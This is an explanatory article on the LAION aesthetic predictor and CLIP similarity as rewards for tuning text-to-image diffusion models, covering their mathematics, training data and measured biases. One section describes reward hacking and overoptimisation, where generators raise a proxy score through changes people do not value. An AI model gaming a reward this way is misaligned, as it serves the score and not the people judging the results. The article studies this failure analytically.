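# Aesthetic predictors and CLIP similarity as rewards for image generators

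## Training an image generator to raise a score

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers first train the network on a very large collection of captioned images, most of them from the web. Many then tune it by using a program to score the images it produces and an algorithm to adjust the network so that later images score higher. Researchers call this score a reward, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a number.

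Much of this work has used the LAION aesthetic predictor or CLIP similarity as a reward. The aesthetic predictor rates how appealing an image is, and CLIP similarity rates how well an image fits its prompt. Both stand in for a human judge, so their value as rewards depends on whether people still agree with them once a generator has learned to score well.

### From noise to picture

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step under the guidance of a prompt. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training recipe a simple form that Stable Diffusion and many other generators inherited. It consists of damaging pictures and training a network to estimate the damage. For each training image the algorithm picks a random step t between 1 and 1,000 and mixes the image with random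 noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the image enters the mixture at step 500 with a weight of about 0.28 and the noise with a weight of about 0.96. By step 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, and for practical purposes only noise is left. The network receives the mixture and the step number (and, in a text-to-image model, the caption c) and estimates the noise. Its training loss is the squared error of that estimate:

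loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

To make a new picture, the sampler starts with an array of pure noise set by a random seed. The network estimates the noise in the array, the sampler removes a portion of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network for the next step. The original method needed all 1,000 steps. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced samplers that work with the same trained network and run 10 to 50 times faster, so tuning studies can use about 50 steps.

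Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, run diffusion on a compressed version of the image rather than on its pixels. They train an encoder to shrink the image and a decoder to restore it. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, and after the last denoising step the decoder turns the grid back into pixels in a single pass. The prompt comes in through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, and inside the denoising network each position of the grid takes in a weighted mixture of those vectors, with weights that depend on what the position currently contains. Stable Diffusion, the open generator used in much of the early work on rewards, has this design.

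Samplers usually also exaggerate the prompt's influence, using a method introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). At every step, the network estimates the noise with and without the prompt, and the sampler amplifies the difference. At a guidance weight of 5, for example, the sampler takes five times the estimate with the prompt minus four times the estimate without it. Stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them.

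### What the training objective leaves out

The loss above has no term for how good a picture looks or whether a finished picture shows what its caption describes. The caption is only an input that helps the network estimate noise. A network that fitted its data perfectly would reproduce the full variety of captioned web images, including dull snapshots, and its pictures would match their captions only as loosely as pictures on the web do. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that many "titles" in one public collection of 100 million photos were automatic file names such as 20160716_113957.JPG. Only 15 million photos remained after filtering for those with a title or description in natural English.

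Imitating the training data more closely would not make the images look better. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) note in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that changing the loss to make a diffusion model fit its data more strictly often makes the images look worse. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) describe the same mismatch between modelling "diverse images from the web" and producing pleasing ones. The usual remedies they list are guidance, to make images fit the prompt more closely, and further training on selected images, to make them look better.

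The aesthetic predictor began as a tool for selecting images. LAION ran it over the English-language part of LAION-5B, its open dataset of billions of web images with their texts, and published subsets of the higher-scoring images. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) reports that the makers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the subset with scores of 5 or more, about 600 million image-text pairs. The predictor had therefore influenced the generator before anyone used it as a reward. But filtering only changes which images the model imitates, whereas tuning with a reward applies the score to the model's own output.

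### CLIP and the cosine

Both scores depend on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. A final step scales the embedding to length one, so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. Embeddings therefore differ only in direction.

Radford and colleagues trained the two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly, so they switched to an easier task, called contrastive, in which the networks only match captions to images. Each training batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion possible combinations of an image and a text, nearly all of them wrong. The loss pushes the embeddings of each true pair towards the same direction and the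 embeddings of false pairs apart. Each image should be more similar to its own caption than to the other 32,767, and each caption more similar to its own image than to the others. An embedding must therefore encode whatever distinguishes a caption from the others in its batch, but the loss doesn't reward it for encoding anything more.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, the cosine is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions.

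Suppose that embeddings had three numbers instead of hundreds, and that a photo of a dog on a beach had the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the text "a dog by the sea" had the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), the cosine would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. If the text "a blank tax form" had (0, 0.28, 0.96), the cosine with the photo would be 0.8 × 0.28, or about 0.22. CLIP would match the photo with the dog. (The figures are invented, and in real embeddings a single position seldom has a meaning that anyone could name.)

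### The two rewards and their appeal

The LAION aesthetic predictor takes an image's CLIP embedding and estimates how much people would say they like the image, on a scale from 1 to 10. This estimate is the image's aesthetic score, and the predictor computes it without using the prompt.

CLIP similarity is the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of an image and its prompt. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed a rescaled version for judging image captions without comparing them to human-written ones, and this version is also common in papers on image generators.

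People who tune generators took to these scores because they are easy to obtain and use. Anyone can download them, since OpenAI published CLIP's code and weights and LAION published the predictor. They take little compute to run, as the predictor adds only a linear model on top of CLIP. They also need no new human labels, which matters because a tuning run uses so many images. Black and colleagues generated and scored 50,000 images in about four hours, in rounds of 256, and updated the generator after every round. Human raters would have had to keep up with that pace. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise justifies using reward models on the grounds that collecting human feedback during training is impractical.

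Both scores are also differentiable, so it is possible to calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker in each color channel would raise the score. Some tuning methods, including that of Clark and colleagues, pass this information back through the decoder and the sampling steps to the generator's weights. Other methods use only the score.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups the rewards in use into measures of aesthetic or perceptual quality, consistency with the prompt, and human preference. Learned preference models, such as PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, are trained on people's choices between generated images. For PickScore and HPSv2, as Clark and colleagues describe, people compared two images that diffusion models had made for the same prompt. Each choice reflects both how an image looks and how well it matches the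 prompt, in whatever mixture the person had in mind. The aesthetic predictor was trained on ratings of individual images, many of them photographs or logos rather than generated images. CLIP was trained without ratings, only on which text accompanied which image. A learned preference model is therefore closer to the judgment a generator's user makes, though it is also a fixed function that a generator can learn to score well on.

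### When the score and the judgment part ways

All of these scores are proxies, measurable substitutes for the human judgment people really want. A proxy can rank ordinary images tolerably and still fail on images made to maximise it. An image's score can be treated as the judgment people would give plus an error. Across ordinary images the error may be modest, and then sorting by score puts most of the better pictures near the top. Tuning, however, searches for images with high scores, whether the scores are high because the pictures are good or because the errors are large. If the search leads to pictures unlike any that the scorer's makers had data on, their tests on ordinary images reveal little about the size of the error there.

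Suppose a hotel chain pays its managers a bonus based on their average star rating on a booking site. At first the managers repair the showers, so guests have a better stay and the rating rises. Then the receptionists start asking only cheerful guests for reviews, which raises the rating without improving anyone's stay. This is reward hacking, which means raising a reward through changes that people do not value. Eventually the managers move cleaners from the rooms to the lobby to collect reviews, and the rating climbs while the hotel gets worse. This is overoptimisation, which means continuing to raise a reward past the point where people find the results better. The owners could have noticed by tracking the share of guests who book a second time, which does not affect the bonus. That share is a held-out score, one that nobody optimised and that is used to check whether things really improved.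 Black and colleagues made a check of this kind when they tuned a generator on ImageReward and tracked its aesthetic score.

Definitions in the research literature differ in strictness. For *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), reward hacking occurs when reward scores go up and people judge the images to be worse. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on a tuning method meant to avoid the problem, adopts a formal version. Write R̃ for the proxy, R for the true reward, and J(π, R) for the average reward R that a generator π earns. Reward hacking is then possible if

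J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R) for some π that maximises J(π, R̃),

where π_ref is a reference generator, in practice the one before tuning. In words, at least one of the generators that do best on the proxy is worse, by the true reward, than the reference. This is a demanding test. A generator that improved for a while, then declined, and ended a little above its starting point would not meet it, although its last stretch of training was plainly overoptimisation. And where the true reward is human judgment, nobody can compute J(π, R) without showing the images to people.

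Researchers do not fully agree on what causes reward hacking. Clark and colleagues take it as a sign of deficiencies in the reward, and suggest that fast tuning methods can help reveal them. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) traces the problem to the tuning procedure, which applies the same reward to every denoising step and so encourages shortcuts such as repetitive structures. The two views are partly compatible. The procedure may affect how soon a generator finds a shortcut, but tuning reinforces the shortcut only because the scorer rates it highly. Newer methods have not solved the problem. *PAST* (August 2026) still calls it unresolved and warns that too much weight on aesthetics or on text alignment can cause distorted structures, lost detail and uniform patterns.

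A held-out score can share flaws with the score used as the reward. The aesthetic score and CLIP similarity are natural checks on each other because only CLIP similarity depends on the prompt, but both are computed from a CLIP embedding of the image. If that embedding misrepresents what a person would see, both scores can be wrong at once. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two scorers with nothing in common.

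## How the LAION aesthetic predictor computes its score

CLIP does nearly all of the computation in the LAION aesthetic predictor. LAION added only 768 weights and one constant, and because the weights are public, anyone can work out exactly how the score behaves. The weights are based on photo-contest votes and ratings by AI enthusiasts, and one man's taste influenced them at several points.

### From an image to a number

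To score a generated picture, the predictor first resizes and crops it to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to ViT-L/14, one of the larger image networks in the CLIP family. The network cuts the picture into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, processes them together and returns 768 numbers. Scaled to length one, these numbers are the embedding, e. The rest of the calculation uses only e, so a detail lost in cropping or encoding, such as a deformed hand in a corner, cannot affect the score.

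The embedding then goes through five linear layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights (a matrix) and adds a constant to each result. In the predictor's code in pyiqa, an open-source library of image-quality measures, the layers turn 768 numbers into 1,024, then 128, 64, 16, and finally one, which is the aesthetic score.

Neural networks normally have a nonlinear activation function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the pyiqa code, the ReLU lines are commented out, so they don't run. Only dropout remains between the layers. It sets randomly chosen values to zero during training and does nothing when the finished predictor scores an image. *aesthetic scorer*, a script in a repository for tuning generators by reinforcement learning, has the same five layers without activations. According to its header, it is based on LAION's original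 inference script.

Without activations, the layers merge. Write W₁ and c₁ for the first layer's weights and constants, and W₂ and c₂ for the second's. Passing e through both gives

W₂(W₁e + c₁) + c₂ = (W₂W₁)e + (W₂c₁ + c₂),

which is a single linear layer with weights W₂W₁. The same step absorbs the third, fourth and fifth layers. Because the last layer returns one number, the merged weights form a single vector w of 768 numbers, and the merged constants a single number b:

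s = w·e + b

The five layers have 927,969 weights and constants, but they merge into a single layer with 769 that gives the same output, apart from rounding. A ReLU between the layers would prevent this, because which numbers it sets to zero depends on the image. The extra layers may have changed the w found in training, since dropout affects a stack differently from a single layer, but the finished predictor can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't.

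Descriptions of the predictor often obscure the fact that it is linear. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on judging the aesthetics of video, calls it a "5-layer MLP" (multi-layer perceptron), a term that usually implies activations. NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Classifier* documentation calls it a "Linear MLP", an odd but accurate phrase.

### What follows from a linear score

Since e has length one, w·e equals the length of w, written |w|, times the cosine of the angle θ between e and w. The whole predictor is then

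s = |w| cos θ + b.

The score depends only on the angle between the embedding and the fixed vector w, so very different pictures get the same score if their embeddings are at the same angle to w. The score always lies between b − |w| and b + |w|, and only the embedding w/|w| reaches the maximum.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose embeddings have three numbers instead of 768, w = (2, 1, 2) and b = 5. The length of w is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so every score lies between 5 − 3 = 2 and 5 + 3 = 8. An image with the embedding (1, 0, 0) scores 2 + 5 = 7. The invented photo of a dog on a beach, with the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), also scores 1.2 + 0.8 + 5 = 7, although the cosine between the two embeddings is only 0.6. To score 8, either image would need the embedding (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).

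The formula for the aesthetic score is therefore close to the one for CLIP similarity. Replacing the prompt's embedding with w/|w|, multiplying the cosine by |w| and adding b gives the aesthetic score. In effect, the predictor compares every image with the same caption, though that caption may not correspond to any words. An image of a lighthouse gets the same score whether or not the user asked for a lighthouse, because the score doesn't depend on the prompt.

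A linear score also keeps rising as the embedding turns towards w. People may like more contrast only up to a point, but the score falls beyond that point only if the extra contrast turns CLIP's embedding away from w. Because w is the same for every image, an optimiser that follows the score pushes the embeddings of all images, whether of dogs or lighthouses, towards it. This may contribute to the loss of variety in generators trained on the score.

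No generator can score above b + |w|, and real images may never reach that score. CLIP maps images into some region of the sphere of unit vectors, and that region may not include w/|w|. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 0.04 above or below zero, so an unoptimised image is very unlikely to align closely with w by chance. Only experiments can show how close an image can come to the maximum score.

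The formula doesn't limit scores to the 1-to-10 scale that raters used. NVIDIA gives the range as 0 to 10, but the code doesn't enforce that either.

### Why so simple a model works

The linear aesthetic score is older than LAION's predictor and was used to steer generated images from the beginning. In December 2021 Katherine Crowson, a developer of image-generation software who posts as RiversHaveWings (2021), described fitting a linear regression to AVA, a collection of photographs with votes from an online contest site. The regression predicted each photo's average rating from its CLIP embedding, and the training set had about 220,000 photos. The fitted weights gave her a direction in CLIP's space that, as she put it, could increase the "aestheticness" of an output. She posted generated pictures of a witch and of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* to show the effect.

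OpenAI soon adopted her procedure to evaluate aesthetic quality automatically. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), its paper on the DALL·E 2 generator, fitted a linear regression to AVA using embeddings from ViT-L/14, the CLIP network that LAION also chose.

Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *CLIP knows image aesthetics*, tested how much aesthetic information CLIP's features contain. Using a smaller CLIP network, they fitted models to 229,971 AVA photos and tested them on the other 25,551. They measured the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which equals 1 when the two rankings agree completely. A linear regression on CLIP features reached 0.683, while the same regression on features from a similar network trained only to name the objects in pictures reached 0.574. Retraining all of CLIP's image network on AVA raised the correlation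 only to 0.731, so the original features already gave a linear model most of what CLIP could learn about these ratings.

Hentschel and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to learning from language. A network trained only to name objects can ignore lighting, contrast and composition, but captions often mention them, along with opinions such as "beautiful" or "ugly". Even without training on ratings, CLIP reached a correlation of 0.435 when they compared each photo with the texts "a outstanding picture" and "a horrible picture". They also tested whether CLIP did better only because it had seen more data. Two CLIP-style networks trained on only 12 and 15 million image-text pairs scored 0.623 and 0.662, while an object-naming network trained on about 14 million images scored 0.554.

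*XPASS-Vis* (2026), which collected ratings of art, fashion and landscape images, again found that unmodified CLIP features did best on average among the networks it compared, with a correlation of 0.706. But all of these tests used existing images rather than images made to maximise the score.

### Two versions, and a choice made by eye

LAION's first version was also linear. According to Schuhmann, LAION trained it on 5,000 image-rating pairs from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a then-new collection of AI-generated images. LAION's project page lists 4,000 samples instead, rated from 0 to 10. LAION used this version to select 120 million web images with scores above 7 and about 8 million with scores above 8. It also averaged the embeddings of the images in each score range, and its search tool could add one of these averages to a text query to return prettier results. Both the score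 and this search method rely on prettier images lying further along one direction in the embedding space.

For version 2, Schuhmann had more data and tried several networks with different numbers of layers and different activation functions. Some networks with activation functions predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but he chose the linear one because, in LAION's "subjective view", it gave the most appealing results when ranking LAION-5B images. The rejected alternative is still available in camenduru's copy of the original repository, *improved-aesthetic-predictor*, which has both a "linear" and a "relu" weights file.

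Schuhmann's choice was defensible because he wanted the predictor to rank billions of unfamiliar web images, and a model that fits a few hundred thousand rated images slightly better can still rank the web images worse. But nobody else can check his comparison, because he made it by eye.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, reconstructed the predictor's history from repositories, dataset pages and an unlisted video in which Schuhmann explains how he made it. They report that he worked alone and chose the mix of training data by "subjective taste", including each dataset once. He had lost some of the code that prepared the data, and in the video he asked for volunteers to reproduce and improve the work. By January 2026, LAION had not released a newer aesthetic model.

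### The ratings behind the weights

LAION trained version 2 on AVA, SAC and LAION-Logos, a set of logos it collected to help the predictor score images containing text. Schuhmann gives different sizes for these datasets than Taylor and colleagues do.

| Dataset | Size given by Schuhmann | Images counted by Taylor and colleagues | Mean ratings per image | Who rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 250,000 photos | 255,530 | 210.1 | Members of the contest site dpchallenge.com |
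| SAC | 176,000 image-rating pairs | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 15,000 image-text pairs | 26,730 | 1.48 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The AVA figures differ only by rounding. For SAC, one figure is probably the number of images and the other the number of ratings, since 146,372 images with an average of 1.2 ratings each make about 176,000 ratings. SAC as a whole has over 238,000 images, according to Biderman in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, so many of them apparently have no rating. Counting ratings instead of images doesn't explain the difference between the logo figures. The public file may have grown after Schuhmann wrote, or he may have used only part of it, but the dataset has almost no documentation to check this against.

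AVA supplies about 60 percent of the 428,632 images, SAC 34 percent and the logos 6 percent, by Taylor and colleagues' count. The raters were a narrow group. AVA's photos and votes come from an English-language site for photographers between 2002 and 2012. SAC's volunteers made pictures with a bot on the chat service Discord in 2022 and voted on them, and the 50 most active supplied 87.4 percent of the ratings. According to SAC's documentation, its raters were mostly developers and enthusiasts of open-source AI, probably living in the United States and Europe, with a leaning towards fantasy and the esoteric. All the generated pictures in the training data came from early systems, so the data includes no ratings of pictures like those from current generators or from generators tuned to raise the predictor's score.

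The reliability of the labels also varies. The predictor was trained to predict each image's average rating, which comes from about 200 votes for a typical AVA photo but only one vote for most SAC and logo images. If individual votes scatter around an image's true average by 1.5 points, an average of 200 votes is typically off by about 0.1 and a single vote by 1.5. This noise partly cancels over many images, but the taste of a small group of raters doesn't, because they prefer the same things in every image they rate.

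Taylor and colleagues point out a more serious problem: the ratings don't all measure the same thing. Schuhmann describes the target as people's answer to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" That describes SAC and the logos, whose raters judged each image on its own. The AVA voters were judging entries in themed contests, such as one for skyscapes, and the site ranked the entries within each theme, so a 6 in one contest may not mean the same as a 6 in another. Taylor and colleagues also cite the AVA paper's finding that photos in contests on negative themes such as fear tended to receive lower scores. A model that treats all the scores as one scale can learn to rate frightening subjects as ugly, when the data may only show that voters score them lower.

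Averaging loses information as well. Suppose one photo's votes are split evenly between 5 and 6, and another's between 1 and 10. Both average 5.5, so the predictor learns to give them the same score. AVA includes the full spread of votes partly for this reason, and the AVA paper reports that the photos that divided voters most tended to be unconventional, for example in their use of photographic technique. A generator rewarded with the average gets no more reward for a picture that some people would love and others hate than for one that everybody finds acceptable.

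The wording of LAION's question seems to be a smaller concern. Offerman's master's thesis at Delft, *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets* (2023), compared it with methods that have more support in research on aesthetics. LAION's question did as well as asking how "aesthetic" an image is, asking people to choose between two images, and first drawing their attention to qualities such as unity and variety. Asking people to rank the images did worse. However, the samples were small, and every image showed a building.

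### Filtering the web

For its published subsets of LAION-5B, LAION applied six thresholds to version 2's scores for 2.37 billion images.

| Minimum aesthetic score | Images | Share of the 2.37 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | about 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | about 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | about 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | about 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | about 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | about 0.03% |

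Raising the minimum score from 5 to 6 removes 49 of every 50 remaining images, and only about one image in 3,800 reaches 6.5. If tuning raises a generator's average score from 5.5 to 7, the new average is higher than the scores of nearly all web images.

Stable Diffusion v1 was trained on the 5-and-above subset, so a study that tunes it for the aesthetic score starts with a generator whose training images were selected using that score. Taylor and colleagues found that researchers commonly fine-tune generators on the 6.5-and-above subset and treat 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality image. It is hard to know whether current commercial generators still depend on the predictor. Stability AI's 2024 description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data.

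Scores from the two versions are not comparable. About 15 percent of English-captioned images score 6 or above with version 1, according to LAION's histogram, compared with half a percent with version 2. An aesthetic score in a paper is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

### Successors

Some later predictors keep LAION's basic design but use different data or embedding models. *aesthetics scorer* uses images from DiffusionDB, a large collection of generated images, and ratings by people on the volunteer image-generation network AI Horde. It supports several versions of CLIP. Ecosyste.ms' *SigLIP-based Aesthetic Score Predictor* entry describes V2.5, which the developer discus0434 first put online in May 2024 and which isn't a LAION release. V2.5 replaces CLIP with SigLIP, a similar pair of networks whose training loss is computed for each image-text pair separately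 instead of against the rest of the batch. SigLIP's embedding space differs from CLIP's, so LAION's w can't be reused and V2.5 had to learn new weights.

Other successors drop the small model on top of CLIP. *AesRM* describes ArtiMuse as a language model with eight billion parameters that also takes images as input. Its developers fine-tuned it on expert scores from 0 to 100, with a separate output symbol for each whole number. To score an image, the model assigns a probability to each of the 101 symbols, then averages the numbers weighted by those probabilities. The score can never exceed 100, and it need not depend linearly on the image.

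*ERNIE-Image-Aes* starts from ArtiMuse and changes the labels. Annotators compared images in pairs in a Swiss tournament, the chess format in which players with similar records meet. Comparing images directly avoids the problem that one rater's 6 may not mean the same as another's. The paper reports that its own model has a rank correlation of 0.7445 with human judgments on a benchmark called ERIA-1K, gives better results than LAION's predictor across varied kinds of image, and has no systematic bias toward AI-generated or black-and-white pictures.

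The 2022 predictor is still widely used. NVIDIA includes it in its tools for filtering training images, and shunk031's copy, *aesthetics-predictor-v2-sac-logos-ava1-l14-linearMSE*, had about 14,000 downloads in one month in mid-2026. The predictor also takes far less compute to run than a model with eight billion parameters.

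## What the aesthetic score responds to

The formula s = w·e + b shows that an image scores well when its embedding points towards w, but it doesn't show which images those are. To find out, some researchers scored large collections of existing images and compared the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. Others changed one property of an image at a time and measured the change in score. The first method covers far more kinds of image, but the groups differ in many ways at once. The second can isolate a cause, but only among the properties the researchers chose to edit.

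### Oil paintings, pots and woodblock prints

Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177, or about 0.07 percent, scored 6.5 or higher. That is more than twice the share among the web images LAION filtered, which was about 0.03 percent. Results varied widely between the museum's departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6 or more | Images at 6.5 or more |
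|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| Modern and Contemporary Art | 865 | 4.73 | 11 | 1 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
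| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor gives its highest scores to Western and Japanese art, and they call this an "imperial gaze". Their figures support a cultural bias less clearly than this conclusion implies, because the departments also hold different kinds of object. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median score as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art has the lowest. Both of those European departments consist largely of three-dimensional objects photographed individually. Taylor and colleagues accept that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the gap. Measuring the rest would require comparing such pictures from different cultures, for example Persian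 miniatures and European oils.

The 177 top images include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two printmakers known for landscapes, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of them. So flat pictures from outside the West can score very well, but nearly all of these examples come from Japanese woodblock printing.

The WikiArt collection allows a cleaner comparison because it consists of visual art, mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 of its images.

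| Group | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre: cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 |
| Genre: portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 |
| Genre: landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 |
| Genre: nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 |
| Genre: illustration | 1,902 | 5.36 | 11 |
| Genre: abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Style: Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 |
| Style: Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 |
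| Style: Romanticism | 7,019 | 5.87 | 371 |
| Style: Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 |
| Style: Pop Art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 2 |
| Style: Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0 |
| Artist: Edouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 |
| Artist: Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 |
| Artist: Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 |
| Artist: Andy Warhol | 107 | 5.22 | 0 |
| Artist: Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |

Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39 percent of the collection but 73 percent of the images that scored 6.5 or higher. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

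The figures for individual artists are the most extreme. Cortès and Blanchard, two French painters of city views, account for 376 of the images that score 6.5 or more. If WikiArt lists all of these as cityscapes, they make up 70 percent of the high-scoring cityscapes, and about 4 percent of the remaining cityscapes reach 6.5, as with landscapes. The high figure for cityscapes may therefore reflect these two painters' styles more than the subject. The score also ranks nearly everything by Blanchard above all but one of Picasso's works, so it isn't measuring what art historians value.

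### What captions can and cannot show

LAION published about 1.2 billion web images with scores of 4.5 or more, along with their captions. Taylor and colleagues asked which words were unusually common or rare in the captions of the 625,000 or so images that reached 6.5. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

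PMI = log [ P(word and top subset) / (P(word) × P(top subset)) ]

If the word and the score were unrelated, the fraction would be 1 and the PMI 0. If the word "boat" appeared in 1 percent of all captions but in 2 percent of captions in the top subset, the fraction would be 2 and the PMI 0.69 (with natural logarithms). A negative PMI means images with the word reach the top subset less often than average.

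Of all the identity terms tested, "woman" or "women" had the highest PMI and appeared in the most captions in the top subset (15,706). Terms for men and for LGBTQ+ people had negative PMI. The LGBTQ+ terms were also very rare in the top subset: "gay" appeared in 102 captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9, "bisexual" in 2 and "non-binary" in none. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more common than chance would predict, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims were less common.

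PMI is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many captions it is based on. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) both have a PMI of −0.95, meaning they occur in the top subset at roughly 40 to 50 percent of the chance rate, depending on the base of the logarithm. But "white" appears in 9,617 captions in that subset and "Latino" in 26, and a search for "white" also finds white dresses and white walls.

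Captions are also a poor record of who is in a picture. Someone who posts a photo of a white man may write neither "white" nor "man", as Taylor and colleagues note about whiteness. A picture captioned "woman" may also have studio lighting, a professional photographer or something else that raises the score. The 25 most common sources of images scoring 4.5 or more are mainly online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts, while the list for 6.5 or more includes several sites where independent artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. If those sites carry more pictures of women, the PMI would be positive even if changing a man into a woman had no effect on the score. The comparison also leaves out the lower-scoring half of the web images, because it starts at 4.5.

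Taylor and colleagues interpret the result as the "male gaze" of Western art. Their WikiArt data fit that interpretation badly, since only three of 1,923 nude paintings scored 6.5 or higher. More narrowly, the caption data show that anyone who trains on the top subset gets a larger share of images captioned as women than the full set contains.

### Changing one thing in a picture

An edited copy of an image has the same subject, pose and background as the original, so a difference in score must come from the edit. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, used such copies to test whether the score depends on skin tone. Xu took 210 real photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces, and 54 faces generated by SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. Xu then made the skin in each picture both darker and lighter by 5, 10 and 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale,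 which gave seven versions of each face, including the original.

Two numbers summarise how the score changed. The fidelity index is positive if the score falls whether the skin gets lighter or darker. The asymmetry is positive if lighter skin scores better than darker skin, and negative if it scores worse.

On the generated faces, the aesthetic score rose as the skin got darker and fell as it got lighter. The asymmetry was −0.211, and the fidelity index was close to zero. Xu also tested best-of-4 selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of four images. Compared with random choice, the selected faces had darker skin by 26 degrees on a scale dermatologists use, or about one level on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. Someone who tested only generated faces would have reported a strong preference for dark skin.

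For the real photographs, the asymmetry reversed direction, to +0.032, and was less than a sixth as large. Best-of-4 selection moved the skin tone by 0.2 degrees, which was not statistically significant. On average, the unedited photo scored near the top, and both darkening and lightening lowered the score. The fidelity index was 0.074.

To check whether skin contributed to this drop, Xu applied the same lightness shift to everything except the skin. This placebo edit gave an index of 0.060, which was not significantly different from the 0.074 for skin. Rotating all the colours in the picture gave 0.032, and blurring the whole picture gave 0.436, about six times the skin figure. The LAION predictor was the only one of four scorers to penalise all four kinds of edit. PickScore, for instance, gave higher scores to strongly blurred photos.

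Xu concludes that the predictor has a "fidelity preference", meaning that it gives a photo a lower score for departing from the original in any direction. The placebo does show that the drop isn't specific to skin. But the term is misleading, because the predictor receives one image and has no original to compare it with. It can only respond to what the edit leaves visible, such as a face that is too pale for the lighting around it. In the formula, a shift in either direction turns CLIP's embedding away from w. The test also included only edits that most people would expect to spoil a photo, so it doesn't show that the score would fall for other departures from the original, such as sharpening the photo or raising its contrast a little.

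The reversal between generated and real faces also needs an explanation. Xu attributes the result on generated faces to lighting and composition that change when SDXL draws different skin tones. Those changes could distort a comparison between different images, but here each face was compared only with edited copies of itself. Perhaps SDXL's faces start out brighter than the faces that score best, so darkening them raises their scores. The sample of 54 faces from three scenes is too small to tell.

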